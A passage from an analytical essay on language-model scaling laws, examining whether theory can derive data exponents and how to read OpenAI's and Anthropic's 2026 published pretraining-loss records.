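The derivation is about the reducible loss, but the tests use the total loss. Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract E when they fitted γ to L_n, fitted the learning curves, or plotted those curves on a common scale. Without that subtraction, both γ and α_D look smaller than they are.

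The agreement can survive this. If a model with D tokens has a loss of about H_n at n = n*, that is true of the totals as well as of the parts above E. Suppose, for example, that the entropy of a text is exactly

H_n = 1 + 2 · n^(−0.6)

in nats. It falls from 3 at n = 1 to 1.38 at n = 16, and a straight line between these points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.28 instead of 0.6. If β is 0.9, dividing by 2β predicts a slope of 0.16 for the total loss over the matching range of D. The total loss would indeed have that slope, although the true exponent of the reducible loss is 0.33.

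The published match therefore supports the link between data and usable context, but 0.185 and 0.141 are probably not exponents of the reducible loss. The fitted slope on TinyStories declines as the fit includes more points. A positive E would produce this decline, but so would a model close to the limit of its context window. The slope on WikiText does not decline, but it is fitted to fewer points.

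Data exponents fitted with E are much larger. The Chinchilla refit gives 0.37, and Barkeshli's two-layer models give 0.41 or 0.51 depending on the parameterisation. Those models saw their data only once. With enough data, the best model that can reuse the same text must do at least as well, so its exponent should be no smaller. If 0.141 were the true exponent for text like this, the single-pass models would be improving faster with data than the best model could.

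Estimates of γ that include a loss floor suggest that the formula could also give larger values of α_D. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted other researchers' measurements of how language models' loss falls with context length. The gap above the floor shrank with exponents of about 0.64 to 0.91, compared with the 0.27 to 0.33 found without a floor. Combined with β of 0.88 to 0.94, these exponents give α_D between 0.34 and 0.52, close to the range of data exponents fitted with E. This is a plausibility check rather than a prediction, because γ and β come from different texts. The fits were also imperfect for models from the Qwen and Llama families, whose loss was still falling at the longest contexts while the fitted curve was levelling off.

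Measuring how much each additional token of context helps could avoid the floor, since E cancels in the difference between H_n and H_(n−1). That difference should fall as n to the power −(1+γ). *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* measures something similar, the benefit of having earlier words in their original order, and finds that it falls with an exponent of about 1.18. If the whole benefit of context fell at the same rate, γ would be about 0.18. It may not, because a word's presence also helps, whatever its position. This leaves a possible range for γ of about 0.2 to 0.9, so the formula can't yet give a reliable exponent for the reducible loss.

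The same problem affects the test of fast learning within the horizon. Cagnetta and colleagues measured δ on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, using only datasets at least ten times larger than the threshold for each distance. This time they did subtract a floor, which they chose for each n to make the remaining curve as straight as possible. Every δ was larger than γ/(2β), as the theory requires, but they had calculated γ/(2β) without subtracting a floor. If the true value of γ/(2β) is 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 0.19, δ must be much larger to satisfy the theory.

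### A rival prediction of one third

The formula γ/(2β) gives an exponent that depends on the text, whereas Liu and Gore predict one third for any text. They attribute this value to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, work out the mechanism. To give one option nearly all the probability, a softmax needs large scores. Let z be their typical size. As z grows, the error on inputs with a clear winner vanishes exponentially. What remains comes from near-ties, in which the best two options differ by less than about 1/z of the typical score. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/z, and so is the loss. Gradient descent increases z at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss:

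dz/dt ∝ 1/z²

It follows that z grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3), whatever the exact frequency of near-ties.

Attention also uses a softmax, to weight earlier tokens. In simple models, a sharply peaked softmax in a middle layer produced the same exponent as one at the output. In the Pythia language models, the scores of some attention heads grew at close to the predicted rate late in training, but the output layer's scores did not. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore therefore think the likely bottleneck is attention rather than the output layer.

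The two theories describe different limits. In the softmax argument, the limit is the number of training steps, which grows with D in a single pass. Cagnetta and colleagues tuned the number of passes for each dataset, so a shortage of steps should matter much less in their experiments. The loss still depended strongly on the number of distinct tokens, which is evidence against Liu and Gore's suggestion that pre-training is limited by steps more than by data, at least for datasets this small. In single-pass training, both limits could apply, and the one under which loss falls more slowly would eventually set the exponent.

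The slopes for TinyStories and WikiText may differ because the exponent depends on the text. They could also differ with the same true exponent if E makes up a larger share of the total loss for one text than for the other. A clearer test would be to train on texts with very different values of β, subtract E from the loss, and check whether the exponent changes as predicted.

### Beyond a few sentences

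Even with the largest datasets in these experiments, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say this tests the theory at the level of a few sentences, enough to include syntax. They have not tested it at industrial scale, where models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

With β = 0.94, a dataset 100,000 times larger would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 14,000. This extrapolation assumes that correlations keep following the same power law, but in WikiText they fall in two stages, and 0.94 describes only the first, fitted up to 32 tokens. The fits also ignore a bump in both datasets' correlations at about 10 tokens. If β changes at longer distances, the horizon will grow at a different rate, and α_D will also change unless γ changes in proportion. Nakaishi also asks whether models still learn quickly within the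 horizon once it includes structures larger than a sentence.

The theory doesn't predict the parameter exponent, α_N. It assumes that the model is large enough for data to be the only bottleneck, and neither γ nor β determines how many parameters a network needs to use a given horizon.

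## What a derived exponent would tell a forecaster

Developers already forecast the loss of large models without a theory, by extending curves fitted to smaller ones. A derived exponent would help them if it made these forecasts more accurate or showed in advance where they would fail.

### How much a forecast depends on the exponent

When data are the bottleneck, multiplying D by a factor R multiplies the data-limited reducible loss by R^(−α_D). If D grows a thousandfold, 14% of that loss remains with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.28, and 8% remains with the 0.37 from the refit of the same experiments. The table also gives a lower and a higher value from the other fits to language models.

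| Data exponent | Share left after a thousandfold increase | Growth in data needed to leave 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25% | 100,000 times |
| 0.28 | 14% | about 3,700 times |
| 0.37 | 8% | about 500 times |
| 0.51 | 3% | about 90 times |

The loss is easier to forecast than the amount of data needed to reach it. With the refit's constants, the data term is about 0.2 nats at 100 billion tokens, so the difference between 14% and 8% of that term is only about 0.013 nats. But to reduce the term to 8%, a developer needs 1,000 times as much data if the exponent is 0.37, and about 9,000 times as much if it is 0.28.

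Over an R-fold increase in scale, an error of ε in the exponent changes the predicted remaining loss by a factor of R^ε. The refit's standard error of 0.02 is then about 15% of the remaining loss over a thousandfold increase and 32% over a millionfold one. A theory has to predict the exponent at least this precisely to be more useful than the fitted value.

### What a derivation adds to a fit

Even a less precise theory could be useful, because a fit doesn't explain why the next thousandfold increase in scale should follow the same line as the last. A derivation gives conditions for this that researchers can check. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, for example, the slope holds as long as token correlations and the value of extra context keep following their power laws. Researchers can measure the correlations at long distances by counting token pairs, so they could detect a change before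 anyone trained a model large enough to be affected by it.

Some theories also predict where the power law ends, such as when the data have no new directions or items left to learn. The loss would then fall faster than the fitted line, so the end of a power law isn't necessarily bad for a developer.

The most useful disagreement between the theories is about what could change the exponent. If Liu and Gore are right that the softmax sets it, choosing different training text would change only the coefficient, and developers should look for alternatives to the softmax. If the statistics of the text set it, developers could change it by choosing different text but not by replacing the softmax. In the feature-learning theory, the exponent on hard tasks depends on whether the network can change its features. A developer who knew which theory was right would know which experiments might lead to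 gains that increase with model size.

### The slope and the constant in front of it

Suppose a new training method gets as much from each token as the old method got from g tokens. The data term B/D^α_D becomes

B/(gD)^α_D = (B·g^(−α_D))/D^α_D

A method that reduces the data needed by a factor of g at every scale lowers the scaling law's coefficient but leaves its exponent unchanged, so a theory of the exponent gives no estimate of g.

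If a method raises the exponent instead, its benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, saves a factor of 1.1 in compute for a training run of 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 for one of 10^25. If the saving grows as a power of compute between those sizes, the power is

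log(4/1.1)/log(10^5) ≈ 0.11

The new compute exponent is then 1.11 times the old one, so the 0.18 implied by the Chinchilla refit would become 0.20. The improvement would be barely detectable in small experiments.

Telling a shift from a change of slope requires training the new method at two or more sizes. In another of Davidson's examples, a company's 2026 algorithms trained with 3×10^25 operations perform as well as its 2025 algorithms would with 10^26, a gain of about 3.3. Trained with 10^25 operations, the new algorithms match an older run that used 2.5×10^25, a gain of 2.5. Equal gains at both sizes would have meant a pure shift.

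Reports of progress often give a single comparison. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI start-up Magic, describes a recipe that matches the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. At an exponent of 0.18, this is equivalent to halving the compute-limited part of the loss. The gain could have come from a lower coefficient, a higher exponent or both.

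### OpenAI's loss record

In late 2026 two leading developers published their models' losses over several years, providing a real case on which to test these distinctions. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The record lists log-perplexity, which is another name for cross-entropy loss.

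Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record two days later for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 base models (models before any reinforcement learning) since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. When two straight lines are fitted to loss against release date, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) in the Swedish outlet Techkoll.

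Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is extrapolated. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. Reducing the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about eleven weeks at the recent rate and almost a year and a half at the earlier one.

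### Why dates can't reveal the exponent

Let effective compute be the compute used in training multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If the reducible loss falls as a power α_C of effective compute, then

yearly fall in loss = α_C × (L − E) × yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute

With a constant exponent and steady growth in effective compute, loss should fall more and more slowly, because L − E keeps shrinking. The break in 2026 therefore means that effective compute grew faster, the exponent rose, or something is wrong with the measurements.

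A graph of loss against date can't separate these, because it shows only the product of the three quantities on the right. Even if we assume an exponent of 0.18, the result depends heavily on E, which nobody has published for OpenAI's code. The table uses an assumed loss of 0.90 before the break and 0.83 after it.

| Assumed E | Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | After the break |
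|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 43 times |

Doubling the exponent while halving L − E would give exactly the same growth rates.

A steeper slope is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With E at 0.5 and effective compute still growing 1.4 times a year, the compute exponent would have to rise from 0.18 to about 1.5, far above any value fitted to language models. But a small change in slope can cause a large one-off drop in loss. If the old and new curves meet at a run with 100,000 times less compute than the frontier run, raising the exponent from 0.18 to 0.20 cuts the reducible loss at the frontier by 21%. If that reducible loss, L − E, starts at 0.4, the cut is 0.08, more than half of the fall from about 0.90 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761.

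gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation, based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI would then have applied all that research at once and used compute it had been unable to put into pretraining before. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, not an established fact.

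That explanation seems the right starting point, since it needs no new scaling law and predicts the break at about the right date. It combines larger runs with accumulated research, and we can't tell from the loss record how much each contributed. If it is correct, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up, unless research or compute keeps growing at the new pace.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a changed exponent, even after several more models. A tenfold increase in effective compute leaves 66% of the reducible loss at an exponent of 0.18 and 63% at 0.20. Outsiders would need N, D and the training compute for every model in the record. They would also need smaller runs with the same recipe, because the 13 models come from several years of changing methods, and a line fitted through them combines the effect of scale with the effect of those changes.

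The measurements are also in doubt. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the record may not correct for the new tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens raises the loss per token by about 5%, even if the model predicts the code equally well. At a loss of 0.9, the increase is 0.047, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected switch could have made the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall afterwards. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact. thezvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

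### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote both Bahri and colleagues' paper and the 2020 measurements of language models, is now chief science officer of Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
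| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year on average. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. METR similarly finds, according to Techkoll, that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's curve had been unusually flat before. That fits gw's account of a company catching up after a delay better than it fits a new scaling law that took hold everywhere at once.

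The two companies used different test data, so it makes no sense to compare 0.225 with 0.732, or one company's yearly fall in loss directly with the other's.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan added that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. This limits how much of the fall larger runs can explain at Anthropic. But an upper limit for most models doesn't show how much compute each one used, so nobody outside the company can plot loss against compute and measure the slope.

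### One company's code

Scaling theories usually assume training and test data come from the same source. OpenAI's models are trained on a broad mixture of data, but the tests on record use one company's code. Code has its own irreducible loss, and if text statistics determine the exponent, it probably has its own exponent too.

Changes in the training mixture can also look like progress along the curve. If we assume for simplicity that only the code in the training data helps a model predict code, raising its share from 10% to 20% doubles the useful data. At an exponent of 0.37, this cuts the data-limited part of the loss on code by 23%, even though the total D hasn't changed and predictions of other text may have got worse. Ord has raised this objection to OpenAI's record, arguing that recent models are trained with more focus on code.

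Some evidence suggests that the problem is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, correcting for tokenizer differences. Losses on the three kinds of data correlated strongly across models. However, each kind combined three datasets, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's record depends on one small dataset from one codebase. A change of test data can also alter the slope without altering the ranking of models.

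### From loss to capabilities

A loss forecast only partly predicts what models can do, because the published losses describe base models, and reinforcement learning adds much of a finished model's ability to solve problems. 机器之心 gives an example from Kaplan's article, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1.

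These scores show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, three METR researchers propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as longer written reasoning. Benchmark scores could then rise while loss hardly changed, as happened before 2026. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation for the mismatch between loss and scores, but they don't explain why the loss began to fall faster. METR says its notes get less review than its reports.

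Loss still helps predict scores. In Ivanov's data, a base model's loss and the finished model's release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of the best open-weight models, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would have missed about half of those models' improvement.
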